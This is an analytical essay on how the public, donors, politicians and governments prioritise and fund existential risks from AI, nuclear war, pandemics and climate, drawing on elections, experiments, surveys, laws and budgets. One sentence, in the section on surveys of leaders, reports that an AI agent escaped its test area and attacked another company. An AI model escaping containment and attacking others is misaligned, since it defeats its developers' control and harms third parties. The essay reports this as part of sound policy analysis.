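Democrats won control of Congress by wide margins in the 2026 midterms. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. But Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that opposition to data centers, which house the computers AI runs on, helped shape key races. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centers, called the midterms a data center election.

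The local ballot measures are the best evidence for a large effect. There were 41 across ten states, and opponents of data centers won 40, according to both Mills and Gage. (Reason, writing the day after the vote, counted two defeats for opponents.) Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same webinar as Buchanan, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

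These votes are unusually clear because each concerned one question and had a direct result, but they were about data centers, which people had plenty of reasons to oppose without thinking about extinction. Voters worried about electricity bills, water and the local environment, and some of those in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Persily thought that broader anxieties about AI also affected how people saw data centers. Those anxieties could include extinction, but a ballot measure can't show how much fear of extinction affected the vote.

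The evidence from the races for Congress is mixed. Reason concedes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. That could be right, but it also means the issue gave voters little reason to prefer one candidate over another.

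Political campaigns treated AI as an election issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about AI or holding technology companies to account, and cites an estimate that these advertisements cost $60 million. It found only two such advertisements from Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight argues that the spending shows which messages work, because campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them. The group campaigns against the big technology companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The advertisements' most common themes were also the cost of living and corruption, not AI's dangers.

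Hashim, Irwin and Ford mention a Montana advertisement in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause extinction. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI and described the subject as "the existential crisis of our time". El-Sayed's Republican opponent lost, but so did Republicans in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, so it would be rash to credit his call for a ban.

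### What the campaign money bought

By November 6, super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the elections, according to Gage. (Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections, but may not give money to candidates.) Groups that favour safety or tighter control of the industry spent $44.4 million, and groups that favour faster development spent $27.9 million. Other counts differ a little. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported $48 million from safety groups and individual donors by mid-October. Hashim and Irwin put the main industry network, Leading the Future, at $28.4 million that month.

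Gage divides the $44.4 million between two factions, so the total does not measure spending against extinction. The Public First network believes advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for the leading companies. The others, whom Gage calls AI populists, think the main problem is who controls AI and want to make it embarrassing for any politician to take the industry's money.

The populists targeted ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. But most were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First's results are better evidence of what the money achieved, because it supported candidates from both parties. Of the nine that Gage lists, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had been worth many votes, the Republicans should have done better. The results are about what we would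 expect if the money had made no difference, although nine races are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Leading the Future, on the other side, did no better, losing all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. It had earlier spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores in New York. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

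The donations show that some people care intensely, but not how many. One company, Anthropic, gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Motives also varied. Donors told Curi they mainly feared that industry spending would silence politicians. One of them, the investor Jacob Eliosoff, had seen cryptocurrency companies do this in 2024 and did not want a repeat.

A small group can still have a large effect on policy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford point out that gun safety and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet people who vote solely on one of them can swing an election. If 1 percent of voters voted based on candidates' positions on AI, and most of them leaned the same way, they could decide a close race.

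### Climate change's longer record

Pollsters have measured the salience of climate change for much longer, and it has stayed low through years of high concern. In January 2009, the Pew Research Center found that 30 percent of Americans called global warming a top priority for the president and Congress, which ranked it last of 20 issues. In January 2020, when the economy was strong, 52 percent called climate change a top priority. By January 2023 the share had fallen to 37 percent, which ranked it 17th of 21. Pew changed its wording from "global warming" to "climate change" after 2009, so the rise since then is less certain than the fall since 2020. A few months after the 2023 survey, 52 percent told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that climate change would end the human race.

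People have also voted directly on climate policies that would impose a cost on everyone. In Washington, a reliably Democratic state, 59 percent of voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016, and 57 percent rejected a different carbon fee in 2018. The legislature then passed a law that makes large polluters buy permits, and in 2024, 62 percent of voters chose to keep it. Voters may be more willing to keep an existing cost than to approve a new one, particularly when it pays for things they can see.

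The American record is some evidence that AI will not become a top issue merely because more people learn of the danger. But Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022, even though far more Americans called the economy a top priority than climate change. Politicians respond to activists, donors and their own convictions as well as to polls on which issues matter most to voters.

### What one vote or one gift can reveal

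A single voter almost never changes the result. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (2012), Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that the average American had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. The chance is higher in local contests but still small. Voting for an expensive policy therefore costs a voter almost nothing in expectation, so a vote is good evidence of what people are willing to endorse but weaker evidence of what they would give up. A vote for a congressional candidate is hardly evidence of views on any single issue, because each candidate takes positions on dozens of issues.

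Gifts, by contrast, cost the donor money, but a person who gives nothing may still badly want prevention. Suppose again that spending $1 billion on prevention lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and that Dana would pay $10 to lower her own chance of dying by the same amount.

| | Money raised | Fall in the chance of extinction | Worth to Dana | Cost to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
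| Dana alone gives $100 | $100 | 1 in 10 trillion | A ten-thousandth of a cent | $100 |
| All 260 million US adults pay $100 | $26 billion | 26 in a million | $260 | $100 |

If Dana thinks only of her own safety, she should donate nothing and vote for a $100 tax on everybody. Neither choice would be mistaken or hypocritical. Economists call prevention a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they pay.

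Concern for others would make her more willing to give, but not necessarily to this cause. On these figures, donations like hers would save one expected life per $125,000, counting only people alive today. Malaria charities save a life for a small fraction of that. She would do more good by giving to them unless she also counted future people or thought her donation would reduce existential risk by far more than assumed here. Small donations are therefore poor evidence that people put a low value on humanity's survival.

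### Games with real money and later players

Economists can separate these motives by paying people according to what they and others choose. In *Cooperating with the future* (Nature, 2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues put online participants into "generations" of five. Each generation had a pool of 100 units, worth real money, and each player could take up to 20. If the five took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next generation. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. Later players had no way to reward or punish earlier ones.

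When players chose individually, they almost always destroyed the pool because a minority took far more than it could sustain. A minority can do this even when most players take less. For example, if three players take 10 units each and two take 20, the total is 70.

The researchers then had players vote, and gave each of them the median amount. With votes of 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20, the median is 10, so the group takes 50 and the pool refills. Under this rule, generation after generation sustained the pool. Voting let the majority restrain the rest. It also reassured players who were willing to hold back if others did, because their sacrifice would not be wasted. When the vote bound only some of the players, the others could still take 20, and the pool usually ran out.

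So most people will give up a little money for strangers who come after them, as long as everyone else has to do the same. This fits Dana's case, and it suggests that private behaviour understates what people would accept as a rule for everyone. But the game differs from extinction in important ways. The sums were small, the players knew exactly how much restraint was enough, and the next generation were people who already existed, so nobody's existence was at stake.

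*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game that comes closer to a catastrophe. The researchers gave six students €40 each and let them pay up to €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, a fair share of €20 each, the students kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they all lost everything with a probability they knew in advance.

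| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short (%) | Expected money for each if nobody paid | Money for each if all paid a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

With their own money at risk, the students responded to probability in a way survey respondents seldom do. No group paid enough when the risk of disaster was 10 percent, which made paying a bad bargain. Half of the groups still paid too little when the risk was 90 percent, even though paying was then well worth it. Evidently, some people who want to avert a disaster will let it happen if they expect others to pay too little.

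Willingness to contribute fell further when the benefits went to people decades in the future. In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013), Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues ran a similar game in which the reward for reaching the target was sometimes cash and sometimes the planting of trees, which would mostly benefit later generations. Every group playing for the trees missed the target. These players seemed less willing to help future generations than Hauser's, but they had no binding vote, and some may have doubted that a few trees would do much good.

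### Donations and willingness to pay

Researchers have studied donations to fight climate change more than donations to prevent extinction. Andre, Boneva and colleagues, in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (2024), asked about 8,000 Americans to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that fights global warming. They carried out the choices of a few participants drawn by lottery. On average, participants gave about half. In the same team's survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, also published in 2024, 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming.

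Americans give much less generously outside such studies. Charities for the environment and for animals together receive about 3 percent of the country's donations, according to the annual estimates of *Giving USA*. People give more freely when a researcher has just handed them the money, and many will split it evenly with whatever cause is offered. The 69 percent didn't have to pay anything. A generous answer to such a question probably means that someone approves of the cause and would pay something, but not necessarily the stated amount.

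Another weakness of stated willingness to pay is that it may not rise with the size of the harm, which matters more for extinction than for almost any other problem. In an experiment from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Respondents seem to have based their answers on sympathy for a drowning bird rather than on the number of birds. If people did the same with catastrophes, they would offer about as much to prevent the deaths of a million people as to prevent the deaths of everyone on Earth. A government that based its budget on their answers would spend far too little on the larger risk or far too much on the smaller one.

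Dana's reasoning about small gifts may also help explain why Americans in the Rethink Priorities survey rated nuclear weapons an important cause but a poor one to donate to.

### Dividing a budget among risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked participants to divide a fixed prevention budget among several independent existential risks. On average, participants spread the money more evenly than was best and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

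To see why an even split can be wrong, suppose humanity must survive two catastrophes, with a 4% chance of surviving the first and a 40% chance of surviving the second. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving both is 4% × 40% = 1.6%. The same rule applies to any number of independent risks: the chance of surviving them all is the product of the separate chances.

Suppose a budget could raise either the first chance from 4 to 9 percent or the second from 40 to 80 percent. Raising the first would give a combined chance of 3.6 percent (9% × 40%), compared with 3.2 percent (4% × 80%) for raising the second. The first option is better because the combined chance grows in proportion to the chance being raised, and the first would be multiplied by 2.25 while the second would only double. Most people would probably choose the second option anyway, because it offers a gain of 40 points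 instead of 5.

Elga described the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter objected that its risks were nothing like real ones. One example combined risks of 98, 91 and 57 percent, which leaves less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving all three. The commenter thought humanity's actual chance of surviving the near future was close to 100 percent. When each risk is 10 percent or less, the chance of surviving the others is close to 100 percent, so reducing one risk lowers the total by nearly the same amount. The total risk then falls by roughly the sum of the separate reductions, and the best use of a small budget is whatever cuts the most risk per dollar.

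Elga replied that if the chances of surviving two risks are *s*₁ and *s*₂, raising the first by a small amount *x* raises the chance of surviving both by *x* × *s*₂, and raising the second by *x* raises it by *x* × *s*₁. Work on the first risk is therefore *s*₂/*s*₁ times as valuable as work on the second.

| Chance of surviving the first risk (%) | Chance of surviving the second risk (%) | Extra value of reducing the first risk (%) |
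|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 900 |
| 75 | 99 | 32 |
| 80 | 99 | 24 |
| 90 | 99 | 10 |

The 80 and 90 percent rows are Elga's own examples. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90 percent. For someone who accepts the public's median estimate, a 5 percent chance of extinction from all causes together, the difference hardly matters. It matters more to specialists who put the danger from AI alone at 25 percent. Even for them, a 32 percent difference is small compared with how much programmes differ in the risk they cut per dollar. It would not change the choice between two programmes if one cut ten times as much risk per dollar as the other.

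Spreading money evenly could still waste money when risks are small. In that case each dollar should go wherever it removes the most risk, and an even split is right only if the first dollars spent on each risk do much more good than later ones. People may also split money evenly across any list of options. Benartzi and Thaler (2001) found that many workers saving for retirement divide their contributions evenly among whatever funds their employer offers. The budget experiment is therefore little evidence of which catastrophes people most want to prevent. It also cannot be used to tell whether they would rather have spent the money on hospitals, because the budget was only for existential risks.

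Elga and his colleagues propose showing decision makers several complete budgets, each labelled with an estimate of how much it would lower the total risk, instead of a list of separate projects. Officials would not have to do the multiplication themselves, but someone would still have to estimate the probabilities, and even the most accurate forecasters disagree by many orders of magnitude about those for AI.

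## How policymakers rank existential risks

Coleman and colleagues asked the public to rank preventing human extinction against healthcare, poverty and other goals, but nobody appears to have asked a representative group of national politicians to do the same. The evidence about policymakers is less direct. Some officials take part in large surveys of leaders and experts, and pollsters have asked small groups of politicians about AI. Governments publish assessments of the dangers they plan for, and a few governments have recently passed laws about catastrophic harm from AI.

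Laws are usually the best guide to which risks policymakers prioritize. A politician can tell a pollster that a danger is grave without having to act on it, and a government that assesses a risk commits itself to little more than paying analysts. But to pass a law that burdens people, legislators have to overcome those people's objections.

### Two surveys of leaders

In August and September 2025, 1,302 people answered the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. They rated the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks over two years and over ten years, on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the respondents, 38 percent worked in business, 24 percent in academia and only 10 percent in government.

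The United Nations (2024) ran a similar survey between February and May 2024 and kept 1,111 responses, 83 of them from representatives of member states. Respondents rated how likely each of 28 risks was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, and how severe the harm would be. The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score.

The table gives the rank of each risk. The surveys describe some risks differently, so the rows match only roughly.

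| Risk | Forum, to 2028 (of 33) | Forum, to 2036 (of 33) | UN, to 2050 (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather (Forum), inaction on climate change (UN) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| War | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Infectious diseases (Forum), new pandemic (UN) | 27 | 22 | 12 |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | 28 | 20 | 16 |
| AI | 30 | 5 | 17 |

Climate risks rank first in both surveys over a decade or more. AI ranks 25 places higher in the Forum's longer-term ranking than in its two-year ranking, the largest rise of any risk. Both surveys predate July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped its test area and attacked another company, so leaders might now rank AI higher over two years as well.

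Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons probably ranked low because many of the Forum's respondents lowered their ratings for events they thought unlikely. The phrase "likely impact" can be read as asking for this. The ranking is therefore closer to a measure of how concerned respondents were than of how bad they thought each disaster would be.

The UN asked about likelihood and severity separately, and appears to have multiplied the two ratings to get its scores. However, a seven-point scale leaves little room to show how much worse the worst disasters are. Suppose people give severe pollution 7 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and nuclear war 3 for likelihood and 7 for severity. Pollution then scores 35 and nuclear war 21. But if the pollution were almost certain to kill a million people, and the war had a 10 percent chance of killing a billion, the war would cause about 100 times as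 many expected deaths.

The UN's ranks also make small differences look large. Climate inaction scored 37.2, "biorisks" (outbreaks of any origin) ranked 11th with 32.3, and AI ranked 17th with 31.0.

Neither survey shows how much leaders worry about extinction. The UN's definition of AI risk mentions inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation, so a respondent who had never considered losing control of AI could still give AI risk the highest rating. One survey included about 130 government employees and the other 83 national representatives, so neither is really a poll of policymakers.

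### Polls of politicians and officials

Polls of politicians have asked about AI in general far more often than about catastrophe. In 2023 YouGov surveyed 108 British members of Parliament (MPs) for the policy network Appraise. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44 percent felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reports that 6 percent thought existing regulators had the skills to handle AI.

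American evidence on state legislators is older and thinner. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and heard from 129 offices, about 2 percent. They asked, among other things, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent of the aides surveyed wanted a mixture of federal and state rules for AI. An aide could hold that view about who should regulate AI without fearing a catastrophe.

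The largest of these surveys, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), covered 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Over that year, the share who thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent, and support for government regulation rose from 56 to 74 percent. But the dangers most officials expected were surveillance (83 percent), misinformation (69 percent) and political polarization (59 percent). The main findings do not cover extinction. Most of these officials did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

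For *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security experts, including former officials and retired officers who no longer make policy. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of pursuing global AI leadership. That majority includes people who found the risk just tolerable, so the result does not show that most respondents thought it too high. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the project.

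ControlAI, a campaign group, asks British lawmakers to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By May 2026, 125 had signed, according to lgonza's Effective Altruism Forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7 percent of MPs had signed. The other 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

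The statement commits signatories to less than a pledge to put extinction first would. It reports that scientists and company leaders "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, whereas it directly asserts that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". A lawmaker could sign it out of concern about cyberattacks and still think extinction very unlikely.

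### How a risk register can miss extinction

Many governments keep a register of national risks, in which officials score each risk for likelihood and impact and plot the two scores on a grid. Britain's *National Risk Register* is the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible, excluding highly unlikely variations, and score it from 1 to 5 on both scales. Deaths are one of several measures of impact, alongside economic cost and disruption to services.

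| Score | Likelihood | Deaths in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 |

Officials assess the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, and of attacks over two. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5 percent over 100 years, the usual median estimate among the American public, and that the danger is the same every year. The chance is then about 0.26 percent over five years, which barely scores 2, and about 0.1 percent over two years, which scores 1. But the register lists each hazard separately, so if four equally dangerous hazards made up the 5 percent, each would score 1 over either period.

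The register includes some very unlikely disasters, so a low likelihood does not by itself keep a risk off it. But the cap on impact scores hides how much worse extinction would be. An accident that killed 1,001 people would get the same top score as the death of all 69 million people in the country. The upper limit of each band of deaths is about five times that of the band below. If the bands continued in this pattern, the 2023 register's worst-case pandemic, with up to 840,000 deaths, would score 9, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11, and the death of everyone on Earth would score 14.

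Some of this is reasonable, because the register helps emergency services, hospitals and councils prepare their response, and nobody can respond to extinction after it happens. The register's limits are therefore weak evidence that ministers don't care about the worst outcomes. The limits are more harmful when officials use the same scores to decide what to prevent, because a programme that made extinction less likely would get no credit for the difference between a score of 5 and one of 14.

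Britain addresses AI risks partly in other documents. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, referred Parliament to the National Security Strategy and the Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers long-term pressures rather than sudden emergencies. The Chronic Risks Analysis is therefore better suited to job losses or growing dependence on AI than to a sudden loss of control.

The United States has used a longer horizon. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, which the research organization RAND (2024) carried out for the Department of Homeland Security. The assessment covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, AI, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that the first four risks were rising or likely to rise and that the two natural ones were roughly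 constant. On the same assumptions as before, a 5 percent risk over a century becomes about 1.5 percent over 30 years, which is harder to dismiss than 0.26 percent.

Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks* that the act passed with support from both parties. It also required officials to prepare a strategy for caring for civilians after a catastrophe. The act is a real commitment, but mostly to studying these risks and coping with disasters that leave survivors.

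### Laws and promises since 2025

California has gone further by placing legal duties on companies through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), the act requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The state can fine companies that break the rules.

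The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, but it requires only that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths, 200,000 times as high. Legislators could therefore have voted for the law without considering extinction.

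The European Union's AI Act has placed binding duties on developers of the most powerful models since August 2025, and its accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks they should assess. Such rules are becoming more alike, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American and international measures repeatedly call for developers to write a safety plan, publish it, test for dangerous capabilities and take steps to prevent catastrophic outcomes.

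In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety warned that much of society's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot reliably stop models from "going rogue" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The sponsors wrote the laws, so they are probably more worried than the colleagues who voted with them.

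Other promises had no legal force when politicians made them. In March 2026 a cross-party group of British MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote about it. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports that members of both parties in the United States had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act by July, and that Britain's new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. The appointment shows that AI matters to the government, but perhaps mainly for economic growth.

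At the end of 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. Earlier that year the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against blocking such laws, as the Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports. But the vote also protected state laws on sexual deepfakes, political advertising and health insurance, so it is weak evidence of how senators rank catastrophic risk.

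These laws involve little public money because companies bear most of the cost of complying. Government institutes that test AI models have budgets, but a legislature can make safety a high priority through regulation without spending much. Judging by budgets alone would therefore understate what California has done.

### Do politicians neglect these risks because voters do?

Leaders and the public seem to disagree most about nuclear weapons. Americans name nuclear war more often than any other likely cause of extinction, while weapons of mass destruction rank in the lower half of both surveys of leaders. Much of the gap is probably because the public was choosing causes of extinction and the leaders were rating harm of any kind, which favours problems that are already happening. In the UN survey, 84 percent of respondents said misinformation was already doing significant harm to a large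 portion of humanity, and 70 percent said the same of inaction on climate change.

The public wants stricter regulation of AI than politicians have delivered. In February 2025, *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported a poll in which the British public favoured far stricter rules than the government did. ControlAI commissioned that poll, but *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026), a later survey with no such sponsor, also found that a majority supported close regulation of AI companies, even if it slowed development. In the United States, 86 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll wanted independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

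Politicians may still be responding to voters in another way. Almost nobody names AI as the issue that decides their vote, so a politician who ignores it risks little. This version of the claim is more plausible, but it can't explain why politicians sometimes act anyway. Congress passed the 2022 act when hardly any voters were asking for an assessment of existential risk. When few voters prioritize an issue, politicians seem free to act on it or not, at least when acting demands little of them.

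Lack of knowledge is an alternative explanation. ControlAI says most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. It has an interest in saying so, since it raises money to brief them, but other evidence gives the claim some support. Some MPs doubted their own understanding of AI in 2023, and 52 percent of the local American officials surveyed felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it.

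ControlAI's meetings are a rough test of whether voters' indifference is all that holds politicians back. About 48 percent of the British politicians who did not already support the campaign signed its statement after a briefing. Their voters' priorities had not changed during the meeting, so something else must also have been holding them back. However, politicians who agree to such a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who decline, and signing is a small commitment. The figures also come from ControlAI, and lgonza belongs to a group that works with it.

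Lobbying could matter as well. In official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Many of those meetings were presumably about investment or public services, not safety rules, and ControlAI had focused on ordinary members of Parliament rather than ministers. The count can't show that companies changed any decision, but it suggests that ministers hear about AI's benefits far more often than about extinction.

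## How much is spent on nuclear, biological, climate and asteroid risks

Nobody keeps a single account of what the world spends on preventing catastrophes, and quoted totals can differ widely. For nuclear war, they range from about $30 million to more than $100 billion a year, mostly because people count different things.

### Why totals differ by factors of ten or more

Estimates of spending on these risks depend most on four choices: whether to include money that reduces the risk only as a side effect, whether to look at governments or charities, whether to use budgets or actual spending, and whether to discount money that does little about the worst cases. All four affect how much the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads, seems to spend on preventing nuclear war.

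Congress gave the NNSA $25.4 billion for the 2026 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Of that, $20.4 billion was for warheads and the factories and laboratories behind them. The main purpose of this money is military, so it isn't dedicated spending on reducing nuclear risk, though supporters of deterrence would say it helps to prevent nuclear war and critics would say it feeds an arms race. Another $2.7 billion went to naval reactors and salaries, and the remaining $2.37 billion was for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, preventing nuclear terrorism and preparing for emergencies.

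Budgets also differ from spending. The agency asked for $32.8 billion for 2027, but a House committee's bill would provide $27.1 billion, so reporting the request as spending could give a figure almost $6 billion too high. The sums that Congress approves can also differ from what is spent in a given year. A separate law gave the weapons programmes another $3.9 billion, available until 2029, and the agency planned to commit most of it in 2026. The programme that protects nuclear material from theft and smuggling requested 26 percent less for 2027 because Congress had given it more than it asked for in 2026 and it was still using the extra money.

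Foundations give about $30 million a year to nuclear security worldwide, roughly an eightieth of the agency's nonproliferation budget, so adding their grants barely changes the total. But a donor may reasonably consider only foundation spending, because foundations pay for work that governments often don't. For example, Longview Philanthropy's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund supports unofficial talks between major powers that can continue when official diplomacy stops.

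Much of the $2.37 billion does little to prevent a war between the United States and Russia or China, the kind most likely to kill billions. In 2026, $531 million was for counterterrorism and emergencies and $525 million for keeping nuclear material secure. Another $809 million was for research on detecting foreign weapons programmes and explosions, which could help verify a treaty between the great powers. The programme for nonproliferation and arms control received $212 million, part of which pays for reviewing export applications. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* counts only a tenth of government spending on nuclear risk for this reason. The same discount would cut the agency's $2.37 billion to $237 million.

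| What is counted | Amount |
|---|---|
| The agency's request for 2027 | $32.8 billion |
| The agency's budget for 2026 | $25.4 billion |
| Nonproliferation and counterterrorism only, 2026 | $2.37 billion |
| The same, at a tenth of face value | $237 million |
| Foundations' nuclear grants worldwide, per year | $30 million |

The largest figure is about 1,000 times the smallest. The tenfold discount is the weakest step, because nobody has measured how much less effective counterterrorism spending is, per dollar, than arms control spending at preventing a great-power war.

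### Nuclear war

80,000 Hours guesses that governments worldwide spend about $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, or $1 billion after the discount. An earlier version of its profile gave a discounted range of $1 billion to $10 billion, which is about 30 to 330 times what foundations give.

The $10 billion estimate is hard to reconstruct. The profile lists $2.5 billion for American nonproliferation and related work, $1 billion for a Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and a few hundred million for international bodies such as the nuclear test-ban organization. These items add up to less than $4 billion. The rest presumably covers countries that publish little, such as Russia and China, or part of weapons spending. The estimate could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, even before anyone applies a discount.

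The figure for philanthropic spending on nuclear risk has a firmer basis. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, puts the total at about $30 million a year after the MacArthur Foundation's departure, while 80,000 Hours cites a fall from around $50 million to $35 million. MacArthur had been the field's biggest private funder. Before leaving, it made over $30 million in final grants between 2020 and 2023, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees*.

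Other funders have since replaced part of the loss. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that the Carnegie Corporation, Longview, Founders Pledge and a fourth funder had pooled $10.2 million to give away over two years. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the group chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications in its first round and gave them $5.44 million. Longview Philanthropy says the promising proposals in that round requested more than $68 million in total, so the grants covered about 8 percent of that amount.

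The pool provides about $5 million a year, a quarter to a third of what the field lost, and its members might have given some of that money anyway. Private funding is therefore probably still between $30 million and $40 million. Even the field's largest remaining funder, Carnegie Corporation of New York, gives little compared with governments. It has given a little over $160 million to nuclear security in four decades, about $4 million a year.

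Spending on nuclear weapons themselves has grown much faster. The nine nuclear-armed states spent $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, up 19 percent in a year, according to a campaign group's count reported by Reuters in *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals, campaign group says* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The United States spent $69.2 billion of that, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026). The one-year increase of about $19 billion is more than 600 times what foundations give to reduce nuclear risk.

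The American budget request for 2027 would widen the gap between spending on nuclear weapons and spending on prevention. It includes 35 percent more for warheads and 1 percent more for nonproliferation and counterterrorism combined. Funding for the arms control programme would stay almost unchanged at $214 million, although New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

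### Biological risks

Foundations give roughly $1 billion a year to biosecurity, about 30 times as much as they give to nuclear security. The biosecurity figure comes from a rough count in early 2024, based on foundations' annual reports and grant databases, with a range of $0.78 billion to $1.6 billion. Four organizations provided most of the money: the Wellcome Trust (about $370 million), the Gates Foundation ($330 million), the vaccine coalition CEPI ($180 million) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation ($110 million). CEPI's figure could be from $27 million to $327 million, because some of its money comes from other foundations on the list and may be counted twice.

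Most of this money goes to ordinary infectious disease research and preparation, as the table shows.

| Purpose | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Rapid vaccine development | 309 |
| Disease surveillance | 205 |
| Research on how germs cause disease | 197 |
| Treatments | 142 |
| Drug-resistant infections | 114 |
| Priorities specific to globally catastrophic outbreaks | 38 |
| Protective equipment | 4 |
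| Oversight of research that could be misused | 2 |
| Other | 24 |

These figures assume that each foundation divides its money equally among the areas it works on, which few foundations do. An independent estimate of spending on drug-resistant infections was $200 million to $230 million, about twice the figure here. Still, catastrophic outbreaks account for only about 4 percent of the total, so even a large error would leave them a minor part of it.

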